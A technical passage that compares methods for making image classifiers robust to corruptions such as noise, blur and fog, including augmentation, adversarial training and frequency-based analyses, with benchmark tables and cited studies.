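| 9 | AugMix | WideResNet-40-2 | 95.08 | 88.82 |
| 11 | AugMix, pruned, binary weights | WideResNet-18-2 | 94.87 | 88.32 |
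| 14 | AugMix without consistency loss | PreActResNet-18 | 94.97 | 86.60 |
| 15 | Gaussian noise in half of each batch | PreActResNet-18 | 93.24 | 85.04 |
| 23 | Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 73.46 |

Nearly all the leading entries use varied augmentation, and most combine it with something else. NoisyMix adds noise and a penalty for unstable predictions. The third entry, which is related to DeepAugment, searches for harmful distortions and uses extra data indirectly, through networks that others pre-trained. AugMix appears by name in six of the top eleven entries. None of the eleven relies on noise alone or on adversarial training alone.

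Several differences in rank have little to do with augmentation. The fourth and eleventh entries both use AugMix and the same pruned architecture, but the eleventh restricts each weight to two values, and its corruption accuracy is 2.6 points lower. Combining several networks adds about 1.8 points with either ordinary or binary weights. If the first-place ensemble works like the one described earlier, it used batches of test images to choose among its networks, and its result needs that caveat.

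Small gaps between methods are even less informative. PRIME ranks one place above AugMix, with a lead of 0.23 points, but the two entries use different networks. In the original AugMix experiments, changing only the network raised the average error from 10.9% to 15.0%. Modas and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by using ResNet-18 for both. PRIME reached 89.8% corruption accuracy and AugMix 88.6%, but PRIME's clean accuracy was a point lower.

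The 14th and 15th entries are easier to compare because they come from the same study and use the same architecture. AugMix without its consistency loss beats augmenting with Gaussian noise by 1.6 points, even though Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Three more entries from that study, ranked 6th, 10th and 17th, use a form of adversarial training, which the next section covers.

### Which augmentation to try first

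For a convolutional network trained from scratch, AugMix without the consistency loss is a sensible first choice. It needs little tuning, excludes the corruptions used in testing, and usually maintains accuracy on clean images. In an independent comparison, Siedel and colleagues found it the most effective of four established methods against corruptions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The consistency loss is worth adding later if memory allows.

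PRIME is the next method to try, particularly for larger images or noisy cameras. The evidence that it beats AugMix comes mainly from its creators' own tests, but training with it took only about 6% longer. If generating augmented images during training is too slow, a developer can prepare them in advance. With four stored PRIME copies of each CIFAR-10 image, accuracy on corrupted images was 88.8%, compared with 89.3% when new copies were generated at every step.

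Someone who starts from a large pre-trained model should measure its accuracy on corrupted images before adding augmentation, because the experiments in this section used convolutional networks and the gains may not carry over to that model.

The four validation corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are the right tool for tuning:

1. Set aside some training pictures and apply the four corruptions to them at all five severities.
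2. Train a baseline and the new method for the same number of epochs, with several seeds each.
3. Vary the strength of the augmentation before anything else. For noise, try σ between 0.1 and 0.5 on half of each batch. For PRIME, multiply all strengths by a common factor.
4. Record clean accuracy and the accuracy on each validation corruption separately.
5. Choose a setting, and only then run the 15 test types.

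The best strength can differ a lot between datasets. Modas and colleagues found that the corruption accuracy of classifiers trained with PRIME peaked at about a fifth of the default strength on CIFAR-10, but at the default on the 100-category ImageNet. Stronger transformations improved corruption accuracy and lowered clean accuracy up to the peak, after which both declined.

A method can improve a classifier's average result while making it worse on most corruption types. Three of the 15 test types are noise. If a method gains 30 points of accuracy on each of those and loses 5 on each of the other 12, its average still rises by 2 points. This happened in Siedel and colleagues' experiments when they trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with TrivialAugment, which applies one random edit to each picture, and added their mixture of noises. The average error over 19 corruption types fell from 37.9%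 to 35.3% because the error on noise roughly halved, from about 55% to 28%. On the 15 types without noise, the average error rose from 33.3% to 37.4%.

A second average that leaves out the noise types reveals this problem, and Siedel et al. and Rusak et al. both report one. Differences from the baseline for each corruption type are even more useful, because noise training can lower accuracy on fog while raising it on frost. The validation set has no fog or reduced contrast, so tuning on it may miss these losses. A developer whose cameras work in fog should collect some foggy pictures and test candidate classifiers on them before choosing an augmentation, even if the benchmark average has gone up.

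## Deciding whether to train against adversarial attacks

Adversarial training computes, for each training picture, a small change that makes the current network do worse, and then trains on the changed picture. The augmentations in the previous section, by contrast, alter pictures at random. Developers use adversarial training mainly to resist attackers, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures somewhat. But it can raise accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures, so it may be useful even to someone who expects no attacks. Whether it helps with these corruptions depends largely on the size of the change, and the sizes that researchers use against attackers are usually too large.

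### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that any network that sometimes fails on noisy pictures should be expected to have adversarial errors too. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, for which a flat plane separates right answers from wrong ones. Let $d$ be the distance from a correctly classified picture to the plane, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry the picture across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate in noise, $\mu$, is the probability that this number exceeds $d$:

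$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$, the plane is $0.1\times2.33\approx0.23$ away from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a typical length of $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.54$. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a change about 24 times shorter than that. With only three pixel values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, which is too short to reach the plane.

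Increasing the plane's distance from the image from 0.23 to 0.5 would require the error rate at the same noise level to fall from 1% to about 3 in 10 million.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, but real networks have curved ones, so Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they measured the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For most images, the results were close to the formula's prediction. In one example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. PGD also found an error in a different category only 0.024 away, so the formula is a rough guide for any single image.

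The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to any classifier, without assuming a flat boundary. If a classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of a picture's noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The errors may be much closer. A classifier therefore needs a low error rate in noise to resist attacks on noisy pictures, but a low error rate doesn't guarantee that it will resist them. The inequality applies only to Gaussian noise, not to fog or changes in contrast.

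Adversarial training can reduce robustness even to noise. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations but labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

On CIFAR-10-C, the link held better. Averaged over all corruptions except Gaussian noise, accuracy was 76.3% for an ordinary WideResNet, 80.9% for an adversarially trained one, and 81.2% for one trained with Gaussian noise up to $\sigma=0.1$. Adversarial training did better than noise training on all five kinds of blur, and raised accuracy on glass blur from 51.1% to 80.2%. Both methods lost accuracy on fog and contrast, for reasons that are discussed in the next section.

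### A test of whether the two are independent

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested whether robustness to adversarial attacks improves robustness to common perturbations, and whether the reverse holds. They sorted part of ImageNet into five broad categories, such as birds and insects, and trained ResNet-18 on them in several ways. Their ten test perturbations included noise, blur, changes of colour and light, covered patches, shifts and rotations. The robustness score is accuracy on perturbed pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss. The table gives some of the scores; the last column is for a PGD attack with full access to the network.

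| Training | Noise | Blur | Contrast | Brightness | Colour | Shift | Mean of all ten | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| With all ten perturbations | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| With PGD pictures | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Training on the ten perturbations made the network far more robust to them but did not improve its robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on adversarial images generated with PGD left the mean at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

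The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second half relies on an average that hides large changes. Adversarial training helped a lot with noise and blur but did harm on contrast, brightness and shifts, so the average depends on which perturbations are included. With equal weights on just noise, blur, contrast and brightness, the average score rises by 0.03. Giving noise a weight of three and blur a weight of four, to match the number of each in ImageNet-C, would make the rise 0.10. Someone testing the same network on ImageNet-C could easily have reported that adversarial training improves robustness to common corruptions.

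The training perturbations were also fairly large. The maximum change to each pixel value varied at random between about 1/255 and 13/255 of the full range, and later work found that sizes near 13/255 do the most harm.

### Adversarial training as a loop

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the ordinary training step:

1. Take a batch of pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a gradient attack on each picture, keeping the perturbation $\delta$ within a radius $\varepsilon$. The attack can take a single step, like FGSM, or several, like PGD.
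3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures and update the weights to lower it.
4. Start again with the next batch. The weights have changed, so the attack has to be computed afresh.

The radius can limit either the largest change to any pixel value ($\ell_\infty$) or the Euclidean length of the whole change ($\ell_2$). For $\ell_2$, the single step is $\delta=\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels.

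Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Training with a single-step attack therefore takes roughly twice the computation of standard training, and ten steps take about eleven times as much. Single-step training is risky at a large radius because the network can learn to resist that one attack while remaining vulnerable to PGD. At a small radius, it works about as well as training with PGD.

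### How the radius changes the result

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, noticed that earlier studies had mostly tested published networks built to resist attackers, without adjusting the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.1/255 upwards. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from about 74.6% with ordinary training to 82.7% at $\varepsilon=1/255$. At 8/255, the usual choice against attackers, it was 73.8%, slightly worse than with ordinary training.

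Kireev and colleagues' explanation is that training with a larger perturbation radius reduces clean accuracy more, and past some point that loss outweighs the added stability. This would also explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions. The adversarially trained WideResNet in the previous experiments did improve on CIFAR-10-C, and Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to its larger architecture and other training settings.

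The next table gives each method's percentage accuracy at its best setting. ImageNet-100 is a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and "AugMix" here means the version without the consistency loss. "Relaxed" is the paper's own variant, explained below.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
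| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial, relaxed | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian noise on every picture | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and relaxed | 94.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by eight to nine points but lowered clean accuracy by one and a half to two points. On the larger images, it raised accuracy under corruption by about one point at most. AugMix alone did better on both datasets without losing clean accuracy.

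How adversarial training compares with adding Gaussian noise depends on how many of the training pictures get the noise. When every picture had noise of $\sigma=0.05$, the network overfitted to that strength, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. Its loss was lowest near $\sigma=0.05$ and higher with weaker noise, stronger noise or none. Adding noise to only half of each batch raised corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%, more than adversarial training achieved. Part of this advantage arises because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Even with noise in only half of each batch, some overfitting remained on ImageNet-100, where the loss at $\sigma=0.2$ was about 1.6 times the loss at $\sigma=0.45$.

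Adversarial training showed no such overfitting, and mixing in clean images made almost no difference (82.4% against 82.7%). One likely reason is that its perturbations are much shorter, since the best $\ell_2$ radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, whereas noise with $\sigma=0.05$ has a typical length of 2.77. Noise training also lowers the average loss at roughly that one length, while adversarial training lowers the worst loss within the radius.

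It is less clear why such tiny perturbations help with corruptions, since the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are at least ten times as large. Kireev and colleagues suggest that, as in the linear case, pushing the nearest errors farther away also pushes away errors in other directions. This is plausible for noise but remains a conjecture for the other corruptions. Penalising large gradients is nearly equivalent to adversarial training at very small radii, but it reached only 78.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, so smaller gradients cannot account for the whole gain.

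### Perturbing the hidden layers

Euclidean length is a poor measure of how badly a corruption damages a picture. In CIFAR-10-C, for example, elastic transformations get *shorter* as their severity rises. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares what two pictures produce inside a network:

$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_l\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, and the constants $\alpha_l$ weight the layers. Across severities, LPIPS had an average correlation of 0.96 with an ordinary network's error rate, compared with 0.81 for Euclidean length. The difference was largest for digital corruptions (0.92 against 0.56), while for noise the two correlations were about equal.

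Training against the worst perturbation within an LPIPS radius is slow, because there is no simple way to bring a picture back inside the limit when a step goes too far. Kireev and colleagues relax the problem. Take a single layer with output $\phi(x)$, and let $h$ stand for the rest of the network. They add the perturbation to the layer's output instead of to the picture:

$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),\,y\big)$$

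This drops the requirement that an actual image produce the perturbed output. The limit is now on ordinary Euclidean distance, so a single gradient step is enough. The full method does the same at several layers at once, including the pixels, each with its own radius.

The relaxed version took 1.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 hours for an earlier LPIPS method that reached only 82.4% on CIFAR-10-C. It beat plain $\ell_2$ training by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.4 on ImageNet-100-C. Adding it to AugMix helped more, with gains of 1.6 and 2.5 points respectively.

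All these scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose each method's radius or noise level by its accuracy on the test corruptions. They also tried more values for some methods than for others. This matters little for a gain of eight points but more for a gain of half a point.

RobustBench shows the effect of the perturbation type on much larger networks. Two of its CIFAR-10-C entries come from one study and use the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture without extra training data. The network trained with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 has 84.9% corruption accuracy and 90.9% clean accuracy, while the one trained with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 has 76.4% and 85.3%. The second network trained on much larger perturbations, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. Extra training data raised the corruption accuracies to 87.7% and 81.8%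 respectively, still below the best entries that used augmentation.

### Class selectivity and opposite effects

In those experiments, one kind of training helped with both attacks and some corruptions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found a property of networks that moves the two in opposite directions. Class selectivity is how strongly a single unit responds to one category more than to the others. (A unit here is one filter of a convolutional layer, with its output averaged over all positions in the picture.) The selectivity index of a unit is

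$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average output for the category that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average output for all other categories. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average for every category and 1 for a unit that responds to one category only.

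To control selectivity, they added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\ln p_y-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The term $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the last, which has to tell the categories apart. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity. For instance, with $\alpha=-2$ and an average index of 0.3, the penalty adds 0.6 to the loss, and training can reduce it by making units respond more evenly.

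For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet-C, $\alpha=-2$ raised corruption accuracy from 13.5% to 17%, averaged over 20 seeds, with gains on all 15 corruption types. Accuracy also rose for ResNet-50 on 14 of the 15 types and for a small ResNet on 14 of the 19 types in CIFAR-10-C. The benefit remained after dividing corruption accuracy by clean accuracy, so a general improvement in accuracy does not explain it. Still, 17% is low, and the gain is modest compared with what augmentation achieves.

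Under FGSM and PGD attacks, the order reversed. At very small perturbations, the results mostly reflected differences in clean accuracy, but as the attacks grew stronger, networks with lower selectivity did worse. The PGD test was milder than its limit of 16/255 would allow. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and each step was 0.0001, so an attack would need more than 600 steps to reach that limit. Part of the study used 40 steps, which can change a pixel value by about 1/255 at most.

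Selectivity and robustness seem to affect each other. Training with AugMix lowered selectivity about as much as setting $\alpha$ between −0.1 and −0.2 does, while training on images perturbed by PGD attacks raised it. Because AugMix lowered selectivity only slightly, this change probably explains only a small part of its benefit.

### Why selectivity might separate the two

Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation based on two measurements. The first is how much each unit's sensitivity varies across pictures. For each picture, they computed the size of the gradient of the unit's output with respect to the pixels, then divided the standard deviation of these sizes by their mean. A unit with gradient sizes of 2, 2, 3 and 3 on four pictures has a ratio of 0.2, while a unit with sizes of 0, 0, 5 and 5 has the same mean but a ratio of 1. Sensitivity varied more in highly selective networks, so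 an attack on any one picture can make use of fewer units than in less selective networks.

The second measurement is dimensionality, the number of independent directions in a layer's outputs. The researchers counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. In early layers, less selective networks had higher-dimensional outputs, and perturbations changed those outputs in more directions. Attacks increased the dimensionality more than corruptions did. The researchers infer that an attack can target the directions that affect the answer, while a corruption spreads its change over many directions, most of which don't.

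This explains the weakness under attack better than the gain on corruptions. Less selective networks were, on average, more sensitive to small input changes, which by itself should also make noise more harmful. Spreading information over many units could plausibly dilute random damage, but these measurements don't test that directly.

The result also seems to conflict with the geometry of noise errors, which predicts that accuracy in noise and resistance to attacks improve together. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem only limits how far away errors can be, and the networks were far from perfect in noise. The flat-boundary formula was tested at noise levels that caused a 1% error rate, whereas most corrupted pictures in Tiny ImageNet-C are misclassified.

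Gradient masking could have made selective networks appear resistant, as it probably did for networks trained at a high softmax temperature and attacked with PGD. Leavitt and Morcos therefore computed perturbations on networks trained without the extra term and tested them on networks trained with it. The more selective networks again did better at high attack strengths, which they take as evidence that masking does not fully explain the resistance. The check is useful but incomplete, because perturbations from one network can fail against another that is still easy to fool, as the opposite effects of learning rate on transfer and query attacks showed. An attack on the scores themselves, such as C&W, would be a stronger test.

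They hesitate to generalise beyond convolutional networks that classify images, and say that applying the extra term to datasets with many categories is an open problem. The selectivity index is also imperfect, since a unit with a little information about many categories gets a low value. Changing selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A's difficult natural photographs.

### Recent tests on clean, corrupted and attacked pictures

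*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. It measured adversarial robustness with FGSM and PGD and corruption robustness with ImageNet-C, dividing both by clean accuracy. Across all the models, the two had no statistically significant correlation.

For 11 models, they could compare an ordinary version with an adversarially trained one:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Relative accuracy under attack | Relative accuracy on ImageNet-C |
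|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Adversarial | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Adversarial training seems to lower accuracy on corrupted pictures, even though the drop from 0.66 to 0.62 is not statistically significant. Those scores are relative to clean accuracy, which also fell by eight points. Multiplying the average scores by average clean accuracy suggests that the ordinary models label about 54% of corrupted pictures correctly and the adversarially trained ones about 46%.

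Another comparison by Hesse and colleagues points to a much larger conflict between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. Models trained for 600 epochs with a recipe called A1, which combines heavy augmentation with a different loss and optimiser, had a relative accuracy of 0.47 under attack, against 0.12 for ordinary training. On ImageNet-C they scored 0.06, against 0.50 for ordinary training. The researchers suggest that long training moves the decision boundaries away from the pictures but overfits to the training distribution. The 0.06 figure needs checking before anyone relies on it, because it implies about 5% accuracy on corrupted pictures, and even AlexNet reaches 21%.

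Some training choices may improve robustness to both attacks and corruptions. Starting from self-supervised weights and fine-tuning the whole network raised relative accuracy from 0.16 to 0.24 under attack and from 0.67 to 0.73 on corrupted images, though only the gain under attack was statistically significant.

The most closely controlled comparison is by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with seven adversarial methods, keeping the augmentation, training budget and radius of 8/255 the same, and used three seeds for each. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that is harder to mislead than PGD alone. These are the average accuracies with basic augmentation, in per cent:

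| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT (the loop above, with PGD) | 85.1 | 51.6 | 76.1 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3 | 53.6 | 76.0 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 52.9 | 75.9 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 | 55.9 | 76.6 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 76.7 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 79.9 |

TRADES penalises differences between a network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights. The other variants change the loss further. EV-AT is the researchers' own method.

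Among the first six methods, accuracy under AutoAttack varies by almost six points but corruption accuracy varies by less than one, so years of work on resisting attacks barely improved corruption accuracy in this test. EV-AT beat plain adversarial training by 3.1 points on clean pictures and 3.8 points on corrupted ones, so most of its advantage on corrupted pictures could come from being a better classifier in general. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C. Its new method had the highest average of the adversarially trained networks, but plain adversarial training came second, only 0.57 points behind.

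Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) collects networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and reports clean accuracies of 82% to 94%. These networks were still substantially less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

Adversarial training with a large radius gained little from good augmentation. In experiments by Sournac and colleagues, plain adversarial training with AugMix reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, less than a point higher than with basic augmentation. Kireev and colleagues reached 86.9% on a smaller network using AugMix without adversarial training.

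### When it is worth the cost

A developer who cares only about corruptions should tune augmentation first and treat adversarial training as optional. It is most worth adding when a network for small images is trained from scratch, already uses AugMix, and there is computing time to spare. Moving from ordinary to relaxed adversarial training raised the training time from 0.8 to 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9 to 6.2 hours on ImageNet-100. That time could instead go to AugMix's consistency loss, which gained about two points in its original tests. The two also work together, and a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix, the consistency loss and relaxed adversarial training has 89.6% corruption accuracy on RobustBench.

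If noise is the main problem, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch takes less compute than adversarial training and probably works better. It reached 55.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100-C, compared with 48.8% for the best adversarial training without other augmentation, but lowered clean accuracy by nearly three points.

For plain $\ell_2$ training with pixel values from 0 to 1, a sensible starting radius is 0.1 for CIFAR-sized images and 0.05 for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The developer should also try smaller and larger values and choose among them using the four validation corruptions. A published network trained at 8/255 is a poor substitute because its radius was chosen for a different purpose. As with noise training, the developer should check each corruption type separately, especially contrast and brightness.

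Someone who also expects attackers has to measure both kinds of robustness, and may have to choose between them. With AutoAugment, Sournac and colleagues' TRADES-EMFF network correctly classified 81.4% of corrupted pictures and 51.2% of pictures under AutoAttack, while their IKL-AT network managed 78.2% and 55.9%. IKL-AT therefore made about three more mistakes per 100 corrupted pictures than TRADES-EMFF, but nearly five fewer per 100 attacked ones.

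## Finding out why a model fails on corrupted images

Noise augmentation and adversarial training both improve accuracy on noise and many kinds of blur but lower it on fog. Benchmark scores measure this loss but don't show its cause. Researchers have looked for the cause in the spatial frequencies a network relies on, its tendency to use texture more than shape, and changes in its early layers during training.

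### Splitting a picture into waves

Any picture is the sum of an average brightness and many striped wave patterns. A pattern's frequency is the number of waves that fit across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad differences, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each pattern is and where its crests lie.

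The row of four grey pixels from the AugMix example (200, 120, 60, 20) splits into three parts:

| Part | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slow wave | 70 | 50 | −70 | −50 |
| Fast wave | 30 | −30 | 30 | −30 |
| Sum | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 |

Corruptions differ in how they affect these parts. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, treating the row as a loop. The fast wave disappears, while the slow wave loses only about 30% of its strength. Halving the contrast halves both waves. Gaussian noise adds about the same amount to every frequency, but photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so noise obscures fine detail first.

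### Measuring sensitivity to each frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested networks on one frequency at a time:

1. Build a striped pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains a single frequency, and scale it to a Euclidean length of 1. The numbers $i$ and $j$ give the frequency in the two directions of the picture.
2. Add the pattern to every test picture, $\tilde x=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$, where $v$ sets the strength and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. Each colour channel is perturbed independently.
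3. Measure the network's error rate on these pictures.
4. Repeat for the other frequencies, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequency in the centre.

The result is a Fourier heat map. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples were far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. With random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

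The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C mostly fits this pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent for an ordinary WideResNet and five variants. Two of the variants first filter the image to remove either high frequencies (low-pass) or low ones (high-pass).

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
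| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 54 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 47 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 62 | 71 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 72 | 85 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 95 |
| Average of 15 types | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 68 | 86 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the network's dependence on low frequencies, which develops because fine detail is unreliable in noisy training images. This dependence helps when a corruption mainly damages high frequencies, as noise and blur do, but hurts when it mainly changes low ones, as fog and reduced contrast do.

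The filters are better evidence of a cause than the heat maps because they change which frequencies the network can use and nothing else about the training. The low-pass filter reproduced most of the pattern, with gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%, but lowering it on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%.

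Some entries in the table fit less well. Noise training lowered accuracy on motion blur, which removes high frequencies. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by five points on contrast and nine on clean pictures, so a general drop in accuracy could explain the loss on contrast, but not the 17-point loss on fog.

Contrast also has a simpler possible explanation. If $\bar x$ is the picture's average brightness and the corruption shrinks all differences from it to a fraction $k$, the change to the picture is

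$$c(x)-x=-(1-k)(x-\bar x)$$

Reducing an image's contrast is equivalent to adding a faint negative of the image. This change counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs are mostly low-frequency, but it weakens all frequencies by the same proportion. A network trained on noise may have learned to ignore faint variations at any frequency, and reducing contrast makes all variations fainter.

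### Where the frequency account breaks down

If frequency were the whole story, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues built "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on it. The heat map improved at low frequencies, but accuracy in real fog got worse at every severity:

| Training | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 |
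|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| With fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

A good heat map therefore does not guarantee robustness to a corruption with the same frequencies. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because too little of a photograph remains without the low frequencies. The positions of the waves probably matter too. Fog noise matches fog's strength at each frequency but arranges the waves at random, and it does not veil the object as fog does.

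AutoAugment largely avoided the trade-off. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits, it improved accuracy on every corruption type except pixelation. But its heat map showed that the network had become less robust at some frequencies.

Later work supports a modest version of the account. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) combined two networks, one specialised in high-frequency corruptions and the other in low-frequency ones. The pair balanced clean and corrupted error better than a regular ensemble of the same size, as we would expect if a single network has difficulty handling both kinds of corruption. Pushing a single network towards low frequencies has achieved less. A training method that did this in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) gained 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C but lost 0.6 on clean images.

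Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) ran the broadest test in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They measured how much of its clean accuracy each network kept when a filter left only the low or only the high frequencies in the images. Across all 48, reliance on low frequencies had no meaningful correlation with robustness. Networks with some ability to use high frequencies tended to be more robust, although the benefit levelled off, and even the network best at using them recognised only 9% of pictures from high frequencies alone.

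These results show that relying less on fine detail is not always better. They are still consistent with the trade-off, because the robustness score averaged ImageNet-C with two other test sets, and gains on noise and losses on fog would partly cancel in that average. Among the networks without adversarial training, reliance on low frequencies did correlate moderately with robustness.

Correlations of this kind may not be causal, as research on adversarial attacks suggests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. The networks' robustness to attacks had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their reliance on a middle band of frequencies. But training other networks to favour that band directly did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring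 low frequencies gave only modest gains. The first networks' reliance on certain frequencies was apparently a by-product of whatever made them robust.

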